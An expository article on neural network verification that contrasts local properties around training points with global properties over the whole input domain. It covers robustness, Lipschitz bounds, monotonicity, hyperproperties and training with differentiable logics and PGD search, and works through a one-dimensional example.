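# Local properties around training points versus global properties over the whole input domain of a neural network

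## What a local property and a global property each require

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and returns another list, such as one score for each possible label. It computes the output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and together they determine f.

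Training chooses the parameters using a training set D, a finite list of pairs (x₀, y₀), each an input with its desired output. A loss is a number that grows as f(x₀) moves away from y₀, and gradient descent lowers the average loss over D by adjusting the parameters in many small steps. The average loss depends only on the values of f at the training inputs, so anyone who needs f to behave a certain way at other inputs has to state that as a separate requirement.

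Many such requirements have the form "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", which *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses as its general pattern. P selects a set of inputs, and Q restricts the outputs on that set. One of the paper's examples comes from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. P holds when the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the advised aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Q requires that the advice "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, which marks the worst option in this system. A single counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, shows that the network does not meet the requirement.

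### Balls, boxes, slopes and directions

P usually describes a ball or a box. The ε-ball around a point x₀ contains everything within distance ε of it:

B(x₀; ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}

The bars ‖·‖ stand for some measure of distance. Work on images mostly uses the largest change in any one coordinate, which makes the "ball" a cube: every pixel may move by up to ε, independently of the others. A hyper-rectangle is more flexible, with its own lower and upper bound for each input variable:

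H(l, u) = {x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i}

The cube is the hyper-rectangle whose bounds are x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε. The input domain X, the set of all inputs the network may receive, is normally a hyper-rectangle too. For images, it is the set of all pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Flinkow and colleagues argue that cubes around data suit images better than they suit other inputs. In a language model's space of sentence representations, a small ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

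Two requirements on f recur throughout the subject. One limits how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant of f over a region Ω, as Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, defines it, is the smallest upper bound on the ratio

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all pairs of different inputs x and x′ in Ω. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so for a single input variable on an interval this constant is just the steepest slope. It belongs to the function and the region together. A larger region contains more pairs, and the constant can only stay the same or rise.

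The other requirement, monotonicity, concerns direction. A network is monotonic in input i if its output never falls when xᵢ rises and the other inputs stay fixed:

for all x, x′ in X: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xₖ = x′ₖ for every other k, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) omits the clause about the other inputs from its formula, which treats the mirror case of an output that must not rise. Read literally, the formula is far stronger than monotonicity. It would require equal outputs for any two inputs that agree on xᵢ, so the output could depend only on xᵢ.

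### Four scopes

The same Q can apply to very different sets of inputs. With ∀ for "for all" and ⟹ for "implies", four scopes cover most of the literature:

1. Training points alone: ∀(x₀, y₀) ∈ D: Q(f(x₀))
2. Regions around training points: ∀(x₀, y₀) ∈ D, ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ Q(f(x))
3. A fixed region: ∀x: l ≤ x ≤ u ⟹ Q(f(x)), where l and u are constants
4. The whole domain: ∀x ∈ X: Q(f(x)), or, for a requirement that compares two inputs, ∀x, x′ ∈ X: Q(x, x′, f(x), f(x′))

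A property of the training points alone can be checked by running the network once per sample. A local property that covers a region around each point already involves infinitely many inputs, and it is much harder to establish in practice. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained a small network with an ordinary loss on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They ran an automatic prover on 200 test images, and it could confirm for only 1.5% of them that the label stayed correct under every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. A wider network with the same training labelled 88.2% of the test images correctly.

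Casadio and colleagues explain that a network would ideally be robust on every input that could really occur. The shape of that set is unknown in most applications, so the union of balls around the training inputs approximates it.

The balls around the training points of MNIST cover almost none of the input domain. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At ε = 0.3, the radius in the MNIST experiment of Flinkow and colleagues, each ball is a cube that spans at most 0.6 of each pixel's range. Its share of the domain is therefore at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and all 60,000 cubes together fill less than one part in 10¹⁶⁹. Volume exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of the domain is visual noise that no scanner would produce. The worrying inputs are realistic digits that lie outside every cube.

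A fixed-region property does not refer to data. For example, the bounds in the ACAS Xu requirement above are distances and speeds that an engineer chose, so replacing the training set would not change them. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) uses a single template for local and fixed-region properties, "for all x in X, if a ≤ x ≤ b then φ(x)", in which a, b and φ may depend on a chosen training point. The property is local if the bounds depend on the training point, and fixed-region if they are constants. A fixed-region property covers the whole domain if its bounds are the limits of the domain. Because the template quantifies over only one input, it cannot express a global requirement on arbitrary pairs of inputs.

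### Where the quantifier stands

What separates a local property from a global one is the status of x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, set the two side by side. A network is locally robust at x₀ if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⟹ f assigns x the same label as x₀

In the local version, x₀ is a given point and only x varies. The global version lets both inputs vary over a region and requires that any two inputs within δ of each other receive nearly the same confidence for every label. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also identify the number of free inputs, one or two, as the essential difference, and observe that most verification work still targets local properties. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes global robustness as local robustness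 enforced at every input.

A local property can be made global by widening the range of the outer quantifier and leaving the inner formula unchanged. "For all x₀ in D, for all x near x₀" becomes "for all x₀ in X, for all x near x₀", where D is the finite set of training points and X is the whole input domain, so the centres x₀ now form a continuum. Training objectives for local properties have the same two layers, one over the data points and one over the neighbourhood of each point. The objective in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) averages over the data and adds, for each data point, a penalty for the worst violation in the cube around it.

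Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows how much the outer quantifier can add. Local Lipschitz robustness at x₀ is the condition

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖

The local condition compares each input within ε of the centre x₀ with x₀ itself, but doesn't compare those inputs with each other. If the condition holds for every x₀, it becomes ordinary Lipschitz continuity with constant L, whatever the value of ε. This is because the straight line between any two inputs can be divided into steps shorter than ε. Every point on the line is now a centre, so each step changes the output by at most L times its length, and the total change is at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

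A global property implies its local counterpart, but the reverse need not be true. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) makes this point for individual fairness, the requirement that a network treat similar people similarly, which holds around each given person if it holds over the entire input space. A local property that holds at one point may also fail at another. Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs, allowing input changes of up to 0.018 and requiring every confidence level to move by less than 0.01. The property held at three of the inputs and failed at two. Fixed-region properties have no such general relation to local ones, because a box may contain all, some or none of the training data.

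### "Global" has changed meaning

Papers on this subject use "global" for at least three of these things, so a reader who assumes it means the same thing in every paper will misread the results.

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), which presents a system for training networks with logical constraints, distinguishes "global" constraints from "training set" constraints. It calls any constraint with a universally quantified input global. In three of the four global constraints in its supervised experiments, that input ranges over an ε-ball around a training sample, and in the fourth it ranges over the line segment between two samples. The ball constraints are scope 2, and "local" is the better word for them. The term "global" made sense in 2019, when most earlier work imposed constraints only at the training inputs. However, when *DL2* reports that a network trained on MNIST reached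 100% on the "global" Lipschitz constraint, it means that a gradient-based search found no violation among pairs of images close to sample images. This result does not give a Lipschitz constant for the network over all images.

Flinkow and colleagues call a property global when constants bound its inputs and it does not depend on a data point (scope 3). The box these constants define may cover only a small part of the domain. Boetius and Leue use "global" for properties over the entire input domain, and they object to local specifications because these cover the input space only sparsely. Their usage matches the ordinary meaning of the word and is worth keeping. The term "fixed-region" can then describe properties over constant boxes, and "local" can describe any property that depends on a data point.

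Definitions of "global" vary. Katz and colleagues define global robustness over any chosen region, and the property is global because both inputs can vary freely within it. Splittgerber reserves "global Lipschitz constant" for the whole of unbounded space, so even a constant valid for every possible image would count as local. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, discusses a global measure that averages local robustness over the distribution of inputs. This average can be close to perfect while the property fails badly on some inputs, so it does not show that the property holds for every input.

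### An example on one interval

Take a network with one input and one output, and let the domain be the interval from 0 to 1. The training set has two points: at x = 0 the target is 0, and at x = 1 it is 1. Suppose training produces this function:

- f(x) = 0 for x up to 0.4
- f(x) = 5(x − 0.4) for x between 0.4 and 0.6
- f(x) = 1 for x from 0.6 upward

The function f(x) = 5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6) uses only two ReLU units and fits both training points exactly. The straight line g(x) = x also fits them exactly, so the two functions have the same training loss.

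Now draw a ball of radius 0.3 around each training point. Inside the domain these are the intervals [0, 0.3] and [0.7, 1], and f is flat on both. Judged there, its slope is 0. Over the whole domain its Lipschitz constant is 5. Other choices of scope give other answers for the same function:

| Which pairs of inputs | Largest output change per unit of input change |
|---|---|
| The two training points | 1 |
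| Two inputs from the same ball | 0 |
| One input from each ball | 2.5 |
| Two inputs from the fixed region [0, 0.4] | 0 |
| Two inputs from the fixed region [0.3, 0.5] | 5 |
| Any two inputs from [0, 1] | 5 |

The row with one input from each ball corresponds to the "global" Lipschitz constraint of Fischer and colleagues, which also compares points across two neighbourhoods. The worst such pair is 0.3 and 0.7, where the output rises by 1 over a distance of 0.4, a slope of 2.5. This shows that the output changes in the gap between the balls, but 2.5 is only half the maximum slope there. If the slope were required to be at most 3, the function would pass at the training points, within each ball and across the two balls, but fail on the whole domain.

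Enlarging the balls until they cover the whole domain does not ensure that L bounds the function's slope if each test compares inputs only with a fixed centre. Covering the domain is easy in one dimension, where two balls of radius 0.5 around the training points are enough. The local Lipschitz condition with a fixed centre then holds at both training points with L = 1. At x = 0.5, for instance, the output is 0.5, which is exactly as far from f(0) as 0.5 is from 0, and every other input in the ball also satisfies the inequality. The same holds by symmetry around x = 1. The function still climbs with slope 5, which the tests miss because they never compare inputs such as 0.4 and 0.6 with each other. Comparing all pairs inside each enlarged ball would have revealed the slope.

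Monotonicity can fail in the same gap. The function f never decreases, so it is monotonic over the whole domain. Consider a new function that matches f except between 0.4 and 0.6, where it drops from 0 at x = 0.4 to −0.5 at x = 0.5, then climbs to 1 at x = 0.6. This function still fits both training points and is flat, and therefore monotonic, within each ball of radius 0.3. Monotonicity also holds when one input comes from each ball, because the output is always 0 in the left ball and 1 in the right. But raising the input from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5, and every counterexample to monotonicity includes at least one input between the balls.

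## Which properties can hold over the whole input domain

Local classification robustness keeps the label constant within ε of a given data point. The obvious global version drops the data point. With F(x) for the label that has the highest score at x, and X for the input domain, it reads

∀x, x′ ∈ X: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x) = F(x′)

On a box-shaped domain, only a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies this.

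### A chain of short steps

The straight line between any two inputs a and b in the box stays inside the box, so we can mark points a = p₀, p₁, …, pₖ = b along it, each at most ε from the next. By the requirement, each point has the same label as the next, so F(p₀) = F(p₁) = … = F(pₖ). Therefore F(a) = F(b) for any a and b, and the classifier gives every input in the box the same label.

A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. On MNIST, where no pixel can change by more than 1, four steps connect any two images at ε = 0.3, and a thousand steps do so at ε = 0.001. The steps need not follow a straight line, so the argument covers every connected domain. Boetius and Leue reach the same conclusion. So do Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, who point out that two inputs can be arbitrarily close together on opposite sides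 of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

The chain breaks if the domain has gaps wider than ε, which categorical inputs create. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier fairness verifiers that split the domain by its categorical features and compare only inputs from the same part. The label then has to be constant within each part, which rules out any classifier whose decisions depend on a continuous input.

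Real images with different labels also have gaps between them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest change in any pixel. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Robustness experiments typically use radii of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. They also prove that if the classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member labels all the data correctly and keeps the label constant within r of every data point.

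A gap of about that width is also necessary. If two differently labelled points lay within 2ε of each other, their midpoint would belong to both ε-balls and would need both labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) states this as a lemma. Local classification robustness is possible around well-separated data because the decision boundary can run through the empty space between the classes, whereas global robustness, which applies at every point in the domain, leaves no room for a boundary.

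### Three weaker requirements

Katz and colleagues limit the change in the scores and allow the label to change. With f_c(x) for the score of label c, they require

∀x, x′ ∈ X: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ |f_c(x) − f_c(x′)| < δ for every label c

This definition allows the label to change where two scores are nearly equal, but it forbids any score from jumping, even if the label stays the same. It also works for networks that don't output labels. Fukuda and colleagues, who still use a version of it in 2026, give the example of adaptive cruise control, whose actions should not change drastically between similar traffic situations.

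The chain argument still applies to this definition, but each step now allows a change of up to δ. At ε = 0.1, ten steps connect any two MNIST images, so no score can vary by 10δ or more over the domain. The closest pair of differently labelled training images is eight steps apart, so if the scores are probabilities, a network can be certain of the right answer on both only if δ is greater than 0.125. A seemingly cautious choice of δ = 0.05 would rule out confident classification altogether.

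A score bound guarantees that the label stays the same if the top score exceeds every other score by at least 2δ. A change of ε in the input can lower the top score by less than δ and raise every other score by less than δ, so the top score remains the highest.

Leino and colleagues take a different route and add an output ⊥, which means that the network declines to answer:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥ or F(x) = F(x′)

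Any chain of inputs from one label to another must now pass through ⊥, so a strip of unanswered inputs at least ε wide separates the labels. In practice, this means running an ordinary classifier and returning its label only if a check shows that the label is constant within ε/2 of the input. If two inputs within ε of each other both pass the check, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so they must have the same label.

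A network that always answers ⊥ satisfies the definition, so satisfying it is informative only alongside the share of real inputs that receive a correct answer. Some networks use a built-in Lipschitz bound to decide when to abstain by answering ⊥, and their guarantee then depends on the code that makes this decision. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier implementations were unsound in ways that could be exploited in certain circumstances, and wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof.

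Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, keep the ordinary labels and require stability only where the network is confident. They measure confidence in label c by its lead over the best rival:

C(x, c) = f_c(x) − max f_c′(x), with the maximum over all labels c′ ≠ c

A classifier is then globally robust for label c at threshold τ if

∀x ∈ X, ∀x′ ∈ N(x): C(x, c) ≥ τ ⟹ F(x′) = c

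N(x) contains every input that a chosen kind of perturbation can produce from x, such as the ε-ball, all brighter or darker versions of an image, or all shifted versions. The requirement applies only when the network's confidence at x is above the threshold τ. Every neighbour in N(x) must then have the same label as x, even if the network has low confidence in the neighbour's label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest τ at which a trained network meets this requirement.

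Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, had earlier defined a one-directional version for detecting attacks. If the classifier gives an input a probability of, say, at least 0.98 of being malicious, changing specified features that an attacker can easily alter must not make it classify the input as benign.

In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues measure confidence by the top softmax probability instead of the lead. Softmax converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In their 2026 paper, they argue that a threshold on only one of the two inputs is often too strict. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. A system that discards every answer below 80% would never act on the "cat". They therefore require agreement only if both inputs exceed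 the threshold. If every answer at or below the threshold counts as ⊥, this two-sided rule is the same as Leino and colleagues' definition.

The table applies these rules to a classifier with two labels, A and B. The score bound is δ = 0.1 and the confidence threshold is 80%. The first two rows use numbers from an example by Casadio and colleagues.

| Outputs at two inputs within ε of each other | Same label | Score bound | One-sided threshold | Two-sided threshold, or abstention |
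|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 51%, B at 51% | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| A at 51%, A at 91% | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| A at 95%, B at 60% | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| A at 95%, B at 85% | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Athavale and colleagues use a network with a single input x and two scores, x and 0, to show how the one-sided and two-sided rules differ. Its confidence reaches 0.75 at x = ln 3, about 1.1, for one label and at about −1.1 for the other, so the confident regions are about 2.2 apart. With ε = 1.5 and a threshold of 0.75, the two-sided rule holds because this gap is larger than ε. The one-sided rule fails because the network is confident at 1.1 but gives a different label at −0.4, which is only 1.5 away.

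A general weakness of confidence thresholds is that the result depends on the scale of the scores as well as on where the boundary lies. In the same network, halving both scores leaves every label unchanged, but the confidence then reaches 0.75 only at ±2.2, and the one-sided rule holds as well. Multiplying the original scores by ten moves the confident regions to within 0.11 of the boundary, and both rules fail. A network that is never confident passes automatically, and two networks that pass at the same threshold are not necessarily equally robust.

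Networks with hundreds of units can satisfy these rules over their whole domain. Athavale and colleagues tested a network with 500 ReLU units that recognises human activities, such as walking, from 561 inputs, each between −1 and 1. They proved the one-sided rule at a threshold of 0.6 for ε = 0.001, a two-thousandth of each input's range. For ε = 0.01, they proved the two-sided rule at a threshold of 0.9 but found a counterexample to it at 0.6.

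### Why a violation takes two runs

All the requirements above are pairwise, as are monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds. Verification papers call them hyperproperties, meaning properties that relate several runs of the same system. A hyperproperty is also called a 2-safety property if two runs are enough to show a violation.

According to Boetius and Leue, finding a violation of a global property takes a second run of the network because there is no reference point. A local robustness property comes with a fixed input x₀ whose correct label is known, so one run at a nearby x′ is enough to decide whether x′ is a counterexample. Without x₀, if the network labels an arbitrary picture "coat", there is nothing to compare that label with. Only a nearby picture labeled "shirt" reveals a violation, and the pair doesn't show which label is wrong. Monotonicity also needs a second run, because a single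 predicted house price cannot show whether the prediction ever falls as the floor area rises.

A global property can involve one run of the network, two runs, or more. For example, "the output never exceeds 5" covers the whole input domain, but a single run can disprove it. Dependency fairness, an example from Boetius and Leue, requires the network to assign the same label for every value of a sensitive attribute when all other inputs stay fixed. If the attribute has six possible values, checking this means comparing six runs.

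Because these pairwise properties have no reference point, they also don't require any answer to be correct. A constant network is monotonic, has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and satisfies all three definitions of global robustness, so correctness has to come from the labelled data. Verifiers check pairwise properties by analysing two copies of the network together.

### Slope bounds everywhere and slope bounds at samples

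Lipschitz bounds can hold over the whole domain without modification. As the previous section showed, if a slope bound L holds around every point, chaining these local bounds along the straight line between any two inputs gives the same bound for the whole domain. The domain must be convex so that the line stays inside it. In a horseshoe-shaped domain, the chain between the two tips would have to follow the curve and could be much longer than the straight-line distance between them, so the resulting bound could be much weaker.

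A bound around finitely many samples gives no such result, as the example with two balls on one interval showed. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, a function that jumps from one label to the other exactly halfway between two training points. This function is flat around each point but has no global Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump, but its slope can be as steep as its weights allow.

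Lassance and colleagues still prefer the local version because they expect a classifier to change sharply near class boundaries, where they argue a global slope bound may not be meaningful. To output exactly 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, a network needs a slope of at least 1/0.212, or about 4.7, between the two closest CIFAR-10 images with different labels.

The objection is weaker if the scores do not have to reach 0 and 1, because stability depends on how far the top score is above the others relative to how steeply the scores change. Leino and colleagues prove that if local Lipschitz constants are enough to certify a finite set of points, then some other classifier gives those points the same labels and can be certified with its global constant. They concede that training may not find this classifier.

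### Where robustness is worth having

Casadio and colleagues argue that small input changes should cause only small output changes on all inputs that could really occur, and that there is no harm if this also holds elsewhere. The same goes for Lipschitz robustness, which is stronger because the permitted output change shrinks with the input change. They consider it the most desirable property but also the hardest to interpret. For example, it is unclear what it would mean for label probabilities to change at most twice as much as pixel values.

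They argue that classification robustness is desirable only in regions without a decision boundary. Anyone who trains for it assumes that the training points lie away from the boundaries, and if they don't, the robustness requirements can contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, contains a duplicate image with more than one label, so no classifier can be correct on both copies, let alone robust. Such cases are rare, though. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the smallest distance between classes to 0.094, about three times the usual test radius.

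The argument about output changes seems right for inputs that could occur. The claim that there is no harm elsewhere is more doubtful, because a slope bound over the whole domain also applies in the gaps between classes, where the label has to change, and limits how quickly the scores can change there.

### All inputs or only plausible ones

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their definition also covers the "meaningless noise" in the pixel box. Restricting it to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. They therefore treat the box as an over-approximation of the set of meaningful images. A proof for the box is valid for every real image inside it, but a counterexample may be noise. For the same reason, the smallest threshold for the box can be higher than real images require.

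In other applications, it makes sense to aim for properties that hold over the whole domain. When the inputs are a few distances, speeds and angles, most combinations are physically possible. In security, the attacker chooses the input. Chen and colleagues point out that the share of test samples at which a model is locally robust is a useful measure only if later inputs follow the same distribution. In malware detection, the distribution often shifts, and attackers may deliberately look for inputs that don't follow it.

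Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, try to cover plausible images only. They use generative models, networks that turn a list of random numbers z into an image. With one generator G_c for each label c, a classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if for every c

P( for all z′ with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε: F(G_c(z′)) = c ) ≥ 1 − δ

where z follows a normal distribution. The definition avoids the chain argument because each generator is supposed to produce a single class. The label c also serves as a reference, so one run is enough to expose a violation. However, ε now measures distance between random numbers, and two nearby lists may produce images that differ by much more than ε in their pixels.

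The guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, and four of the images were rubbish or misidentified. They also measured the accuracy of eight classifiers on unperturbed generated digits. All eight scored above 99% on the MNIST test set. On generated digits, they scored between 97.8% and 99.6% when the generator was trained on the ordinary training images, and between 92.8% and 97.7% when it was also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted images.

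Two generators trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave similar results, so Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that the choice of generator does not matter dramatically. But similar results are not surprising when both halves came from the same source, and the drop with altered training images suggests that the choice does matter. Fijalkow and Gupta did not measure the full robustness property because it would have taken tens of thousands of local checks per classifier, each taking dozens of seconds to a few minutes. Even a perfect score would not cover images that the generator rarely or never produces.

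## Training against violations near the data points

Engineers can train a network toward a local property by searching the region around each data point for a violation, then adjusting the parameters to reduce it. They have to search because a training set rarely contains enough violations. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, recall that imposing constraints only on the training images in their earlier experiments had little effect on what the networks learned.

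Write θ for the network's parameters and V(x₀, x) for a number that measures how badly the network violates the property at an input x near the data point x₀. Training then looks for

min over θ of the average over (x₀, y₀) ∈ D of [ λ · loss(f(x₀), y₀) + (1 − λ) · max over x ∈ B(x₀; ε) of V(x₀, x) ]

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, the second is the worst violation in the ball, and λ sets the balance between them. Each round of training has four steps:

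1. Draw a batch of training pairs (x₀, y₀).
2. Search the ball around each x₀ for the input x* with the largest violation.
3. Compute V(x₀, x*) and add it to the prediction loss.
4. Adjust θ by a small gradient step that lowers the total.

The search starts over in every round because changing θ to remove one violation can create another. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives the same scheme for any property of the form "for all x, if P(x) then S(x)", where the search covers the set of inputs that satisfy P. That set can also be a fixed box, such as the ACAS Xu region.

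The choice of λ matters a good deal. In their first experiments, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tuned it by trial and error, which they later judged unfair to some of the methods they were comparing. They now use GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts the two loss terms' weights during training so that neither term's gradient is much larger than the other's.

### Turning a formula into a loss

A formula is either true or false, but gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually. A differentiable logic supplies one. In DL2, Fischer and colleagues use these rules:

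- "t ≤ t′" becomes max(t − t′, 0)
- "φ and ψ" becomes V(φ) + V(ψ)
- "φ or ψ" becomes V(φ) · V(ψ)

V is never negative, so the sum is 0 only if both parts are 0, and the product is 0 if at least one part is. DL2 has no separate rule for "not", so it rewrites "not (t ≤ t′)" as "t′ < t" and adds a constant penalty if the two sides are equal. Fischer and colleagues prove that V is 0 exactly when the formula holds. An overview table in the 2025 framework paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps the sum and the product, which would make "φ and ψ" count as satisfied when only one of them holds.

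Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained a classifier of German traffic signs with a constraint on groups of signs. For danger signs, the total probability p of the group has to be either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, so that the network commits to a type of sign even when it confuses two signs of that type. DL2 turns this into

V = max(p − 0.02, 0) · max(0.98 − p, 0)

Between the limits 0.02 and 0.98, V = (p − 0.02)(0.98 − p), which is about 0.19 at p = 0.3. The slope of V is 1 − 2p, so gradient descent lowers p if it is below one half and raises it if it is above. Training with DL2 raised the share of test images on which a search found no violation from 63.61% to 88.61%, while accuracy fell only from 98.66% to 98.27%.

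Fuzzy logics are the main alternative. They give each formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 minus that degree. The logics differ in how they combine the truth values of a formula's parts. Gödel logic, for example, takes the smaller of two truth values for "and", so each gradient step improves only the part that is currently less true.

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* objects that the theorem about V = 0 is of little use, since the loss in practice is never exactly 0. The theorem also doesn't explain why a lower loss should bring the network closer to satisfying the formula. For formulas without quantifiers, the paper proves a replacement in which e^(−loss) equals a graded measure of satisfaction. This gives every value of the loss a meaning, but "for all x in the ball" is a quantifier, so the search still has to handle it.

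### Searching the ball

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at an input in the ball and computes how V changes with each input variable, keeping θ fixed. It then moves every variable a small step in the direction that raises V and resets any variable that has left its range to the nearest limit. It repeats this a few dozen times and returns the final input.

Fischer and colleagues considered including the ball in the formula, so that points outside it would add to the loss. But the penalty for leaving the ball and the penalty from the rest of the formula can differ greatly in size, and the search then mainly reduces one of them. They therefore remove the ball from the formula and move the point back into the ball whenever the search leaves it.

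PGD can miss violations even in one dimension. Take the function from the first section, which is 0 up to x = 0.4 and then climbs with slope 5 to reach 1 at x = 0.6. Let the data point be x₀ = 0 and the radius 0.5, so that the search covers the interval [0, 0.5]. The property is that the output stays within 0.2 of f(0):

V(x) = max(|f(x) − f(0)| − 0.2, 0)

V is 0 up to x = 0.44 and climbs to 0.3 at x = 0.5. A search that starts at 0.46 moves right and ends at 0.5, the worst input. A search that starts at 0.1 stays there and returns 0, because V is flat. V is also flat at 0.42, even though f is already rising there. A random starting point has a 12% chance of lying beyond 0.44, so thirty random starts would find the violation about 98% of the time. In a ball with 784 dimensions, however, the violating part may be a far smaller share of the volume.

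The original DL2 search lowers the loss of the negated formula instead of raising the loss of the formula itself. In the example, this gives the search a slope to follow between 0.4 and 0.44, so a start at 0.42 now succeeds. But the slope disappears beyond 0.44, so the search has no slope to follow to the worst input at 0.5.

PGD returns an actual input in the ball, so the violation there is a lower bound on the worst violation in the ball. Training reduces this lower bound. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used Auto-PGD, a variant that adapts its step size, because ordinary PGD often fails when its settings are poor. They ran 20 to 40 steps from 3 to 70 random starts during training, and doubled the number of steps for testing. A stronger search is less likely to miss a violation, but it can still miss one.

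### Three measures of success

Casadio and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure how well a network satisfies a local property:

- Satisfaction on random samples is the share of randomly chosen inputs from the balls at which the property holds. They call it constraint accuracy.
- Satisfaction under attack is the share of data points around which a search such as PGD finds no violation. They call it constraint security.
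- Proved satisfaction is the share of data points for which a verifier proves that the property holds throughout the ball. They call it constraint satisfaction.

In the one-dimensional example, the property holds at 88% of random inputs, and the data point also passes a PGD attack that starts at 0.1, but a verifier would reject it. Proved satisfaction cannot exceed satisfaction under attack on the same data points, since no attack can succeed where the property holds throughout the ball. The measure based on random samples has no fixed relation to the one based on attacks, but it usually gives the highest figure. Casadio and colleagues measured 100% and more than 98% on random samples for two of their properties, and didn't pursue that measure further. Fischer and colleagues used the name "constraint accuracy" for what is now called constraint security, so their figures below are results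 under attack wherever the constraint covers a ball.

### Constraints on samples and constraints on balls

Fischer and colleagues trained some networks with constraints on only the training samples and others with constraints on the balls around them. Their Lipschitz constraint limits the difference between the network's scores for two images to L times the distance between the images. In one version both images are training samples, and in the other each can be any point in the cube of radius 0.3 around its sample. The table gives the figures before and after they added the constraint to the loss.

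| Dataset and scope | L | Accuracy | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, samples | 1.0 | 99.54% → 97.90% | 9.65% → 99.90% |
| MNIST, balls | 0.1 | 99.62% → 99.56% | 0% → 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, samples | 1.0 | 92.66% → 89.08% | 5.62% → 99.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST, balls | 0.3 | 92.79% → 81.10% | 0% → 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10, samples | 1.0 | 91.39% → 90.57% | 5.00% → 99.41% |
| CIFAR-10, balls | 1.0 | 92.11% → 92.05% | 0% → 99.55% |

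Only the CIFAR-10 rows use the same L for the sample and ball constraints. In those rows, the ball constraint surprisingly reduced accuracy less than the weaker sample constraint, but the search took only five PGD steps and may have missed many violations. Fischer and colleagues didn't report how well the networks trained on samples satisfied the ball constraint when a search looked for violations, so we can't tell from the table how much training on samples helps enforce the property in the balls.

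Their robustness results need more caution. As written, the ball constraint requires the log-probability of the true label to exceed 0.52, which is impossible because a log-probability is never positive. Casadio and colleagues read 0.52 as a probability. On that reading, every misclassified image violates the constraint at the centre of its own ball, so a network cannot satisfy it on more images than it classifies correctly. Yet the CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 92.18% and a reported constraint satisfaction of 99.95%. The code may have compared raw scores with 0.52, as an example elsewhere in the paper does. A network can satisfy that version by raising the scores of all labels together, which does not make the predicted label more stable.

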